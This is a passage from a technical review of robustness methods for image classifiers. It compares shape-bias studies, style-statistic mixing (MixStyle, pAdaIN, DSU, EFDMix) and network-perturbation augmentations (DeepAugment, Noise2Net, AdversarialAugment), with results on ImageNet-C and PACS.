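Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong augmentation. They think it helps because the stylized images vary widely in appearance while staying fairly close to natural photographs, and they regard the higher shape bias as a by-product.

The table supports both parts of this explanation. Adding painted styles to edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images by about ten points. Blending these stylized edge maps with photographs added another seven, even though it brought back natural texture and cut the shape bias from 90% to 63%. Accuracy fell as the proportions of the blend moved towards either extreme. Styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, which fits the results of StyleAugment.

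Another experiment suggests that ordinary networks already compute many of the features they need. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the scale and offset that its normalization layers apply to each channel. When they retrained these on images with one type of corruption, accuracy rose from 61% to 83% on speckle noise and from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur. Doing the same with stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The corruption scores are not fair benchmark results, because the network had trained on the corruptions in the test, but they show that giving existing features different weights can improve accuracy substantially. Stylized training may therefore mainly change which features a network uses, rather than create new ones.

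#### Wider comparisons

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, including blur, noise, colour changes, simulated weather and geometric distortions. They then tested the networks on 17 altered image sets. Five had changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and twelve had digital degradations, such as noise and blur.

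Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the degraded ones. The shape explanation predicts the opposite for corruptions. The only evidence for these trends is a curve fitted through the results, with no measure of how closely the results follow it. The improvement on the style sets is also partly circular, because the cue-conflict images used to calculate the shape bias score are one of the five style sets.

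Some augmentations improved robustness without altering texture. Shifting images sideways raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on the degraded sets and from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style sets. Each augmented training set was twice the size of the original, so some of that gain may come from longer training.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Shape bias did not explain robustness across the whole collection. The only consistent relationship was that accuracy on ordinary images fell as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training, higher shape bias was associated with moderately better results on sketches, renditions and stylized pictures, but not on corrupted images. Among adversarially trained networks, results first improved as shape bias rose, then worsened.

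They also found that relying on shape is different from relying on low frequencies. The network trained only on stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, but it kept 56% of its clean accuracy on images without high frequencies, while the ordinary network kept 63%. A network that ignores fine detail therefore hasn't necessarily learned to recognise shapes.

### Do ordinary networks really rely on texture?

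Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the argument's first premise. They object that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues shows which one decides its answer, and that this may simply be the more conspicuous cue. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would lose without that cue, and it leaves out colour.

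They find three faults in the test. The texture pictures contain colours and pieces of shape (a chair texture includes parts of chairs), so an answer counted as "texture" may rest on colour or shape instead. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from all over the image. The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

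#### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed each cue separately and measured the loss of accuracy. They chose 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, the overall layout of the object.
- Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the form of its parts.
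- A bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but preserves strong edges, reduces texture.
- Converting the image to greyscale removes colour.

Twenty people classified the images by clicking on category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

| Accuracy kept (Burgert and colleagues) | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
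|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This result counts against the texture hypothesis. The pieces in the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide and still contain their texture, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have still performed well.

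How much a network relies on texture also depends on the type of image it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost much more accuracy than others when texture was reduced. Fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above, so texture is probably a good guide to their class.

#### How the original reading could be defended

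The dispute is partly about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues contrast texture with the *global* shape of an object. They allow a texture to contain small shapes as long as its statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture. Burgert and colleagues count many such details as local shape. Their own results confirm that the basic ResNet-50 hardly needs the global layout, since it kept 83% of its accuracy when they shuffled nine large pieces of the image. The success of BagNets, which use only small patches, supports the same conclusion.

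The comparison between cues is also uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid leaves about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would probably have reduced the networks' accuracy more, but it would also have blurred the outlines. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, which may themselves reduce accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

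Control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues partly answer the objections to the forced choice. In one, people told to ignore shape and report the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Icons alone seem unlikely to have such a strong effect. In another, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker, which supports the complaint about backgrounds, but the network trained on stylized images still gave more shape answers than the ordinary one.

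People might also favour shape because they can't tell what the texture is, and so fall back on shape even when they try to report the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising texture. With Mummadi and colleagues' stylized photographs, shape answers rose from 11 to 34 and texture answers fell from 39 to 2, and both changes increased shape bias.

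Their own test presents the cues separately, showing shape-dominated objects such as hourglasses as clean outlines and textured ones such as strawberries as rearranged patches. It records how highly the network ranks the correct class. The texture share for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. The lower figure depends on which objects they chose, so it doesn't prove the network uses the two cues equally on ordinary photographs. But the gap is too large to treat 22% as a fixed property of ResNet-50.

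### When texture helps: frequency shortcuts

The shape explanation also assumes that corruptions destroy texture. Some corruptions, such as heavy noise or blur, clearly do. But low contrast weakens coarse and fine patterns equally, so a shift from texture to shape can't easily explain why stylized training also reduced the error on low-contrast images.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, studied when frequency shortcuts help and when they hurt. A frequency shortcut is a small set of waves in the Fourier spectrum that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Many of these shortcuts correspond to textures, because regular patterns such as stripes concentrate their energy in a few waves.

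To find frequency shortcuts, Wang and colleagues divide the spectrum into large blocks and draw many random selections, each containing 60% of the blocks. They filter training images to keep only the selected frequencies, then measure the network's loss on each class. They keep the selections with the lowest loss and repeat the search within them using smaller blocks. After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum remains for each class (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If the network still recognises enough images of a class from those frequencies alone, they count the class as having a shortcut.

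The study found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. These shortcuts can support good accuracy on shifted test sets that largely keep the original texture, but they hurt accuracy on renditions such as cartoons and sketches, which have different texture. Of the shifted sets used in the study, ImageNet-C seems closest to keeping the original texture, at least at its milder severities. Relying on texture is therefore not always a weakness when images are corrupted.

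In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, networks that could recognise some images from high frequencies alone also tended to do better on corrupted images. The improvement levelled off, however, and even the best network recognised only 9% of the high-frequency images on average. This is a correlation, and better training may have produced both abilities.

The best-supported claim is that stylized training shifts a network's answers from texture towards shape. The change from 22% to 81% was measured with the same images and scoring, so flaws in the test are unlikely to explain it. Ordinary networks rely heavily on local detail, which includes the shapes of parts as well as texture. Little evidence supports the claim that shape bias itself protects against corruptions. Mummadi and colleagues increased shape bias without improving robustness, and obtained their best robustness with a fairly modest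 shape bias, so variety in the training images is the better explanation. Shape may still matter for sketches and other renditions, where the original texture is missing.

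## How does mixing style statistics inside the network prepare it for unseen kinds of image?

AdaIN alters the channel statistics of a feature map, and a decoder turns the result into a stylized picture. MixStyle changes the same statistics inside the classifier during training and passes the altered features directly to the later layers, without producing a picture.

*Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes the method for domain generalization, in which a network trains on images from several sources, called domains, and must then work on a domain it has never seen. For example, it might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches.

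### Why channel statistics carry style

AdaIN can restyle a picture without moving anything in it because a channel's mean and standard deviation reflect the style, while the positions of the channel's high values show the shapes.

For brightness and contrast, this separation is exact in the first layer. Suppose every pixel value X becomes aX + b, with a above zero. A first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of nearby pixel values, so its output z becomes az + bW, where W is the sum of its weights. The channel's mean μ becomes aμ + bW and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so the normalised value

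(z − μ) / σ

stays the same. The two statistics hold every trace of the change. Brushstrokes and pencil lines also alter the arrangement of values, so for them the separation is only approximate.

Style statistics are enough to tell domains apart. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and plotted the statistics from the first of its four blocks of layers. The images formed a separate cluster for each domain. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) uses the same property to sort training images into likely domains when they have no domain labels.

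### MixStyle step by step

For each image in a batch, the program picks a random partner from the same batch. If the domains are known, it can pick a partner from a different domain. Let x be a channel of the image's feature map and y the same channel of the partner's feature map.

1. Normalise the image's channel: x̂ = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x).
2. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.1), and use it for all the image's channels.
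3. Mix the statistics: β = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(y) and γ = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(y).
4. Rescale: MixStyle(x) = γx̂ + β.

The image keeps its label. The channel in the AdaIN example has values 1, 7, 9 and 15, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. If its partner has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and λ = 0.9, the mixed mean is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2 and the mixed standard deviation is 5.5. The normalised values −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 become 1.5, 8.1, 10.3 and 16.9.

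About four in five draws from Beta(0.1, 0.1) fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most images keep nearly all of their own style or take nearly all of their partner's. Zhou and colleagues found that a distribution with more weight in the middle lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Replacing the style completely every time also gave slightly lower accuracy than mixing (82.1% against 82.8%), though that difference is close to the variation between runs.

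MixStyle runs about half the time during training. It treats the means and standard deviations as constants when computing gradients, so the network cannot learn to cancel the change. MixStyle has no learned parameters and needs no decoder, so it takes far less computation than stylizing images during training.

MixStyle runs only during training. Mixing trains the network not to rely on style to predict the label, so it can use a test image's own features. Mixing in a random partner's style at test time would make the prediction depend on chance. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) is an exception, since it also adjusts the style of test images.

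### Which layers to mix

The usual test for these methods is PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on three domains and test it on the fourth. They repeat this with each domain held out in turn and average the four accuracies. The networks normally start with weights pretrained on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues compared different positions for MixStyle in the network on PACS and on person re-identification, the task of finding pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. They scored re-identification by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the correct matches rank nearer the top of the search results.

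| MixStyle after (Zhou and colleagues) | PACS accuracy | Person retrieval, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 79.5% | 19.3 |
| Block 1 | 80.1% | 22.6 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 81.6% | 23.8 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 82.8% | 22.0 |
| All four blocks | 75.6% | 10.2 |
| Blocks 1 and 4 | 76.3% | 11.1 |

Adding MixStyle after the last block makes the network perform much worse than it does with ordinary training. In a ResNet, the step after this block averages each channel over all positions, so the final classification step receives only the channel means. With MixStyle, it receives λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(y), a mix of the means of image x and its partner y, while the label still describes x alone. MixStyle is active half the time, and λ is below one half in half of all draws, so in about a quarter of cases the classifier has to predict x's label from means that come mostly from y, which often belongs to another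 class.

Zhou and colleagues' plots fit this explanation. The statistics cluster by domain in the first three blocks and by class in the last.

The two methods described next are exceptions to the rule against using deep layers. They work well throughout the network, probably because they disturb the class information less.

### Variants

#### Swapping statistics: pAdaIN

*Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) introduced a closely related method, pAdaIN, shortly before MixStyle. It gives each image all of its partner's statistics, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0. This swap can happen after any convolution, with a probability of 1% at each. A ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions, so about four in ten training passes include a swap. On CIFAR-100, applying pAdaIN only in the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.1%, while applying it in the first two blocks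 gave no benefit.

Nuriel and colleagues argue that pAdaIN makes a network rely less on an image's overall brightness, contrast and colour without making it ignore texture. To test this, they froze trained ImageNet networks and fitted a simple classifier of surface textures to their features. Texture accuracy was highest at the same swap rate that gave the best object accuracy, but it fell slightly, from 89.2% to 88.7%, in a network trained on both stylized and ordinary images. pAdaIN also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes from 24.5% to 26.0%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a network can get better at recognising sketches without losing its ability to recognise texture.

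#### Drawing new statistics: DSU

MixStyle and pAdaIN can produce only statistics that lie between those of two training images, or match one of them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, draw new ones at random around the image's own:

β = μ(x) + ε₁S_μ and γ = σ(x) + ε₂S_σ, with ε₁ and ε₂ drawn from N(0, 1).

Here S_μ is the standard deviation of the channel's mean across the images in the batch, and S_σ is the same for its standard deviation. If a channel has a mean of 8 in one image and S_μ is 3, its new mean will usually lie between 2 and 14. The more a channel's statistics vary between images, the more the method changes them. Li and colleagues call the method DSU, for domain shifts with uncertainty.

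The size of the changes matters. On PACS, DSU reached 84.1%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary training, but random shifts of the same fixed size in every channel lowered accuracy to 76.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.3% when Nuriel and colleagues replaced an image's statistics with random numbers instead of those of a real image.

DSU worked best when applied at all depths of the network. It varies each image's statistics around their original values, so most of the class information in the last block should survive.

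#### Matching the whole distribution: EFDMix

Two channels can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different values. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, therefore transfer the full set of values. Their method, EFDMix, sorts both channels and pairs the values by rank:

new value of xᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)y₍ᵢ₎,

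where y₍ᵢ₎ is the partner's value with the same rank as xᵢ. Suppose the partner's values are 10, 10, 30 and 30, which have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. A complete exchange turns 1, 7, 9 and 15 into 10, 10, 30 and 30, whereas AdaIN would turn them into 6, 18, 22 and 34. Both results have the same mean and standard deviation, but only the first has the partner's two-level pattern of values.

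Zhang and colleagues show that feature values in real networks are far from normally distributed, and that their skewness alone separates the PACS domains fairly well. Sorting these values adds almost no time.

#### Choosing harmful statistics

Just as adversarial noise training looks for the noise that causes the most errors, adversarial style methods look for the most harmful change in statistics:

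minimise over θ: E[ max over Δ of L(f(X; μ + Δ_μ, σ + Δ_σ), Y) ],

where Δ stands for the changes to the means and standard deviations. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) describes a cheap way to do this with a gradient reversal layer. Training computes how to lower the loss, and this layer flips the sign of the result for the parameters that control the style change. One pass therefore makes the styles harder and the classifier better.

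The same paper warns that the features can collapse if nothing limits the changes, since the easiest way to raise the loss is to destroy the information the classifier needs. It applies the idea to microscope images of cells, where the unwanted "style" comes from differences between laboratory batches. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a milder concern, that a network trained on altered styles may neglect useful information in the original images. It adds a step that mixes features to preserve what the network learned from the training domains.

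Adversarial styles seem most useful when the training data has little variety. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022) trained networks on a single PACS domain and tested them on the other three. Adding adversarial styles to L2D, an existing method for this task, raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 69.3%.

### Accuracy on unseen domains

The next table gives PACS accuracy for each held-out domain. All the networks are ResNet-18s, and the last column shows the average accuracy that the same paper reports for ordinary training.

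| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixStyle, random partners (Zhou and colleagues) | 82.3% | 79.0% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| MixStyle, partners from other domains (Zhou and colleagues) | 84.1% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| pAdaIN (Nuriel and colleagues) | 81.7% | 76.9% | 96.3% | 75.1% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| DSU (Li and colleagues) | 83.6% | 79.6% | 95.8% | 77.6% | 84.1% | 79.0% |
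| EFDMix, partners from other domains (Zhang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 79.4% | 96.8% | 75.0% | 83.9% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement is on art paintings and sketches. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 77.0% accuracy on art and 69.2% on sketches. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes, because the networks were already pretrained on photographs from ImageNet.

The ranking of the variants is uncertain. MixStyle averaged 83.7% in the original paper but 82.9% when Zhang and colleagues reran it with partners from other domains. That 0.8-point gap is about as large as the gaps between methods. Mixup, which blends whole images and their labels, scored 78.5%, slightly below ordinary training, so the benefit does not come from blending images in general.

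The gains are larger when the training data is scarcer or less varied. Zhang and colleagues also trained on one PACS domain at a time and tested on the other three. Average accuracy was 46.6% with ordinary training, 51.7% with MixStyle and 54.4% with EFDMix. In *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave the network only ten labelled images per class from each training domain, and MixStyle raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.7%.

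MixStyle helps much less when domains differ in something other than style. On Office-Home, which shows household and office objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, it raised average accuracy only from 64.7% to 65.5%. All of this gain came from clip art, where accuracy rose by four points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other domains differ mainly in viewpoint, which mixing channel statistics cannot reproduce.

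#### Retrieval, street scenes and a video game

In person re-identification, each set of cameras has its own lighting, backgrounds and resolution. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on one collection, Market1501, and tested it on another, Duke. MixStyle raised the mAP from 19.3 to 23.8, while random erasing, a standard augmentation for this task, lowered it to 14.3. Li and colleagues started from a stronger baseline, which scored 25.8 with ordinary training. MixStyle raised that to 28.2 and DSU raised it to 32.0.

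Li and colleagues also trained a segmentation network on street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested it on photographs of real streets from the Cityscapes dataset. The overlap score, mIoU, was 37.0% with ordinary training, 38.3% with pAdaIN, 40.3% with MixStyle and 43.1% with DSU. They suggest that DSU suits this task because its changes are mild enough to preserve fine detail.

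Zhou and colleagues also tested MixStyle in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They trained an agent on 500 levels of CoinRun, a game of collecting coins and avoiding obstacles, and tested it on new levels of the highest difficulty. MixStyle improved the agent's performance on the new levels and narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Adding it to selective noise injection, a method designed for this problem, also helped. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

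### The DomainBed objection

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) questioned whether specialised domain generalization methods do better than careful ordinary training. It introduced DomainBed, a common testing framework, and compared eight such methods with ordinary training on seven datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. Every method had the same network designs, basic augmentation and number of tuning trials.

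Ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result listed. Across all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate. In real use, developers have no labelled images from the unseen domain to tune a network on. Many researchers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, and some may have used the test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed this, the average accuracy of ordinary training rose from 67.0% to 68.9%, a larger gain than most of the differences between methods.

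The study did not test MixStyle or its variants, but the objection also applies to them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 82.5% on PACS, three points below DomainBed's, and the MixStyle network scored 86.2%. Much of MixStyle's apparent advantage could therefore come from a weak baseline. DomainBed's ordinary training also includes random colour changes and conversion to greyscale, which vary some of the same properties as MixStyle.

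Zhang and colleagues replied by testing EFDMix under DomainBed's rules. It reached 87.9% on PACS, 1.2 points above ordinary training. In their usual set-up with a ResNet-50, the gain was 4.4 points. EFDMix still seems to help in a fair comparison, but the gain is about a quarter as large, and the result covers only one method and one dataset.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their results do not refute earlier work, since other methods might also improve with better tuning. They also doubt whether the test is realistic, because someone who needs to classify cartoons would do better to collect and label a few.

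### Corruptions, frequencies and clean accuracy

Mixing statistics gives a modest improvement on ImageNet-C. With a ResNet-50, pAdaIN lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 72.8, and DSU lowered it from 76.2 to 73.4. Training on both stylized and ordinary images lowered it more, by 7.4 points.

The reported gain from pAdaIN may be too large. Nuriel and colleagues list the same baseline mCE that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for their ResNet-50, but a lower clean error (22.9% rather than 23.9%). If they took the corruption scores from the older network, some of the gain comes from better general training rather than from pAdaIN.

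Adding pAdaIN to AugMix on CIFAR-100 raises a similar doubt. In a ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, it lowered the error on corrupted images from 34.4% to 31.6%, but it lowered the error on clean images by more, from 21.0% to 17.3%.

Nuriel and colleagues explain the gains by saying that weather and contrast corruptions change an image's global statistics, while noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression mostly alter fine detail. Their ImageNet-C results fit this explanation poorly. The error relative to AlexNet fell by 11 points on pixelation and 6 each on contrast and JPEG compression, but only 2 each on fog and brightness. DSU also improved most on pixelation, by 11 points, and neither paper explains why.

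Unlike noise training, these methods are unlikely to make a network ignore high frequencies. MixStyle multiplies every wave within a channel by the same factor, γ/σ(x), and leaves its phase unchanged. Only the channel's mean, which is its constant part, changes differently. Coarse and fine patterns within a channel therefore keep their relative strengths, although the balance between channels can shift. This is consistent with the small gains on noise for pAdaIN and DSU, which are 2 to 5 points in relative error.

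*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) splits the features into a high-frequency part, treated as structure, and a low-frequency part, treated as texture. It changes the statistics of only the low-frequency part, to keep details that AdaIN would lose.

Mixing style statistics does not seem to reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.6 points with pAdaIN and 0.4 points with DSU, and on new images from the PACS training domains it stayed at about 99.5% with MixStyle. By contrast, training a ResNet-50 on a mix of stylized and ordinary images lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points. Mixing statistics probably avoids this loss because it leaves many training passes unchanged and never redraws the image.

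Zhou and colleagues describe MixStyle as independent of the network's design, but they tested it only on convolutional networks. The formulas would also work in a vision transformer, with the mean and standard deviation taken over patches. Like ImageNet-C, PACS is a weak test for large models trained on web images, because their training data already includes the kinds of image it contains.

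## How can a perturbed neural network produce useful training images?

DeepAugment perturbs the internals of a separate network that produces pictures, and the classifier trains on the distorted images. MixStyle instead alters the classifier's own features. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in the same 2020 paper as ImageNet-R.

### DeepAugment step by step

DeepAugment uses two existing image-to-image networks. EDSR is a super-resolution network, trained to turn a small picture into a larger, sharper one. CAE is a compressive autoencoder, whose first half compresses a picture into a short code and whose second half rebuilds the picture from that code. With their normal weights, both networks return an image close to the original.

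The program sends the training images through each network one at a time:

1. With a probability of 5%, it reloads the normal weights and applies a new random selection of changes to them. It may negate weights, set them to zero, transpose filters or convolve them with random filters.
2. It picks random changes to the activations, such as flipping them, negating some of them or applying an extra activation function.
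3. It passes the image through the network and makes the activation changes at various layers.
4. It saves the output with the original label.

Each set of weight changes is therefore used for 20 images on average, while the activation changes are new for every image. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) counts 17 hand-written weight operations for EDSR and 9 for CAE. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the selection.

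The classifier trains on the clean images and both distorted sets together, so each photograph appears in three versions. As with Stylized-ImageNet, the distorted versions stay the same throughout training.

### Why the distortions follow the picture

If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum z = w · x of the features x in the layer below, changing its weights by δ changes its output by δ · x. This change depends on the features, whereas Gaussian noise has the same distribution whatever the picture shows. Altering the weights on features that respond to edges does almost nothing in a patch of clear sky, where those features are close to zero, but can change the output a great deal in a patch of fur.

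For small changes, the same holds for the whole network. Write c(X; φ) for its output on image X with weights φ. Then

c(X; φ + δ) ≈ c(X; φ) + J(X)δ,

where the matrix J(X) lists how fast each output value changes with each weight. The first term is close to the original picture. The second is the distortion, and it varies with X even when δ stays the same. DeepAugment's changes are much too large for this approximation, but each layer still multiplies its altered weights by features that come from the image.

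A perturbed network usually preserves an image's content because it was trained to reproduce images and keeps much of that ability when only some of its operations change. It is also convolutional, so each layer moves information only a short distance and applies the same filters everywhere. An altered filter can recolour a dog or blur its fur, but it can't easily move the dog's head. The object can still become unrecognisable, and DeepAugment doesn't check for this.

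The same property limits the kinds of changes these networks can make. Basart (2021), one of DeepAugment's developers, notes in the doctoral thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that the team did not try networks that change an image's geometry. AugMix includes geometric changes, which may be one reason the two methods combine well.

### What DeepAugment gains on ImageNet-C

With a ResNet-50, DeepAugment lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it further to 53.6. The last two columns of the table show the relative errors averaged over the three noise types and the twelve other corruptions, respectively. Like the mCE, they are percentages of AlexNet's error.

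| Training (Hendrycks and colleagues, ResNet-50) | Clean error | mCE | Noise types | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7 | 82 | 76 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 | 51 | 73 |
| Stylized images | 25.4% | 69.3 | 67 | 70 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 67 | 65 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5% | 64.0 | 56 | 66 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 23.2% | 67.0 | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment, both networks | 23.3% | 60.4 | 49 | 63 |
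| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 45 | 56 |

DeepAugment's lead over AugMix comes mostly from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, the two methods differ by less than two points. DeepAugment does slightly better on noise than training on speckle noise does, although it never adds noise to the pixels directly. Some of its operations, such as zeroing or negating random activations, probably leave a similar grain in the image.

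DeepAugment lowered the relative error on all 15 corruptions, including fog (from 66 to 58) and contrast (from 71 to 61), whereas Gaussian noise training improves accuracy on noise but reduces it on fog and contrast. The smallest drop was on zoom blur, from 80 to 76. Adding AugMix lowered the zoom blur error to 61, which fits Basart's remark about geometry, since zoom blur smears an image outwards from its centre.

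The two networks help with different corruptions. On pixelation, the relative error was 46 with EDSR and 63 with CAE, compared with 77 for ordinary training. EDSR lowered the error on JPEG compression by ten points, while CAE did not help. CAE did better on fog and brightness. Using both networks lowered mCE by at least 3.6 points compared with using either alone, though that classifier also trained on three versions of each photograph instead of two.

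Hendrycks and colleagues also compared augmentation with extra data. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, had an mCE of 51.7 after pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures. Trained with DeepAugment and AugMix instead, it reached 44.5. The pretrained version was still more accurate on clean images, with an error of 17.8% against 20.1%. DeepAugment also helped on ImageNet-R, but it did little for photographs of storefronts or clothing.

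### Noise2Net: untrained networks

If the distortions matter more than the network's original task, an untrained network might do as well. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with Noise2Net, which sends each image through four blocks of the form

Block(x) = x + ε · f(x),

where f is a small convolutional network with random weights and ε is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. In DeepAugment the image survives because the network has learned to reproduce it. Here it survives because each block adds its input back to the output.

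Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch, and new filter sizes and spacings for every epoch. It also gives each image in a batch its own random network. To do this in one pass, it stacks the colour channels of all the images into one input and uses grouped convolutions, which apply a separate set of filters to each group of channels. EDSR and CAE would apply the same distortion to a whole batch, so DeepAugment processes images one at a time and saves them in advance, whereas Noise2Net can make new distortions throughout training.

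Ordinary training has an error rate of 63.9% on ImageNet-R. The error was 60.3% with EDSR, 58.5% with CAE, 57.8% with both, 57.6% with Noise2Net and 56.0% with all three. Noise2Net, which is untrained, did as well as the two trained networks together, although drawing new distortions throughout training may have given it an advantage. The published comparison covers only renditions, so it doesn't show whether Noise2Net would match DeepAugment on noise or blur.

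### AdversarialAugment: searching for the worst weights

DeepAugment requires someone to write suitable operations for each network. Calian and colleagues replace them with a search. Their method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, looks for the change in weights that makes the classifier do worst on the resulting image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f(c(X; φ + δ)), Y) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ν‖φᵢ‖ in every layer i.

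The classifier f has parameters θ, and c is the image-to-image network, which Calian and colleagues call the corruption network. The original weights φ of c stay fixed, and each image gets its own perturbation δ. Adversarial noise training (ANT) instead learns one noise distribution for all images.

Without the limit ν, δ could equal −φ, which would fool the classifier by setting all the weights to zero and making the picture blank. The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights, so layers with larger weights can change more. Calian and colleagues set ν to 0.015 on CIFAR-10, so a layer whose weight vector has length 20 can change by a vector of length at most 0.3.

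For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It starts from a random δ within the limit.
2. It computes how the classifier's loss depends on each weight of the corruption network, and moves every weight by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a layer has gone past its limit, it shrinks that layer's δ to fit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for ten rounds in all on CIFAR-10 and three larger ones on ImageNet.
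5. It makes the distorted image, checks it against the original, and trains the classifier on the result.

The check uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. If the distorted image x̂ differs too much from the original x, the program blends them as (1 − γ)x + γx̂. It measures the SSIM at nine values of γ, fits a quadratic curve to the results and uses the curve to pick the most distorted blend that is still similar enough to x. The curve can fit poorly, so the limit on distortion is only approximate.

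AdA depends on its search. When Calian and colleagues used only the random starting point, without the search, the average error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.4%, barely better than the 29.4% of ordinary training. Two rounds of search reduced it to 17.9%, and four to 14.9%. Ten rounds gave 15.5%, so more than four seem unnecessary. DeepAugment works without a search, probably because its random changes are far larger. Negating a layer's weights is a relative change of 200%, compared with AdA's 1.5%.

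### When would either method work in theory?

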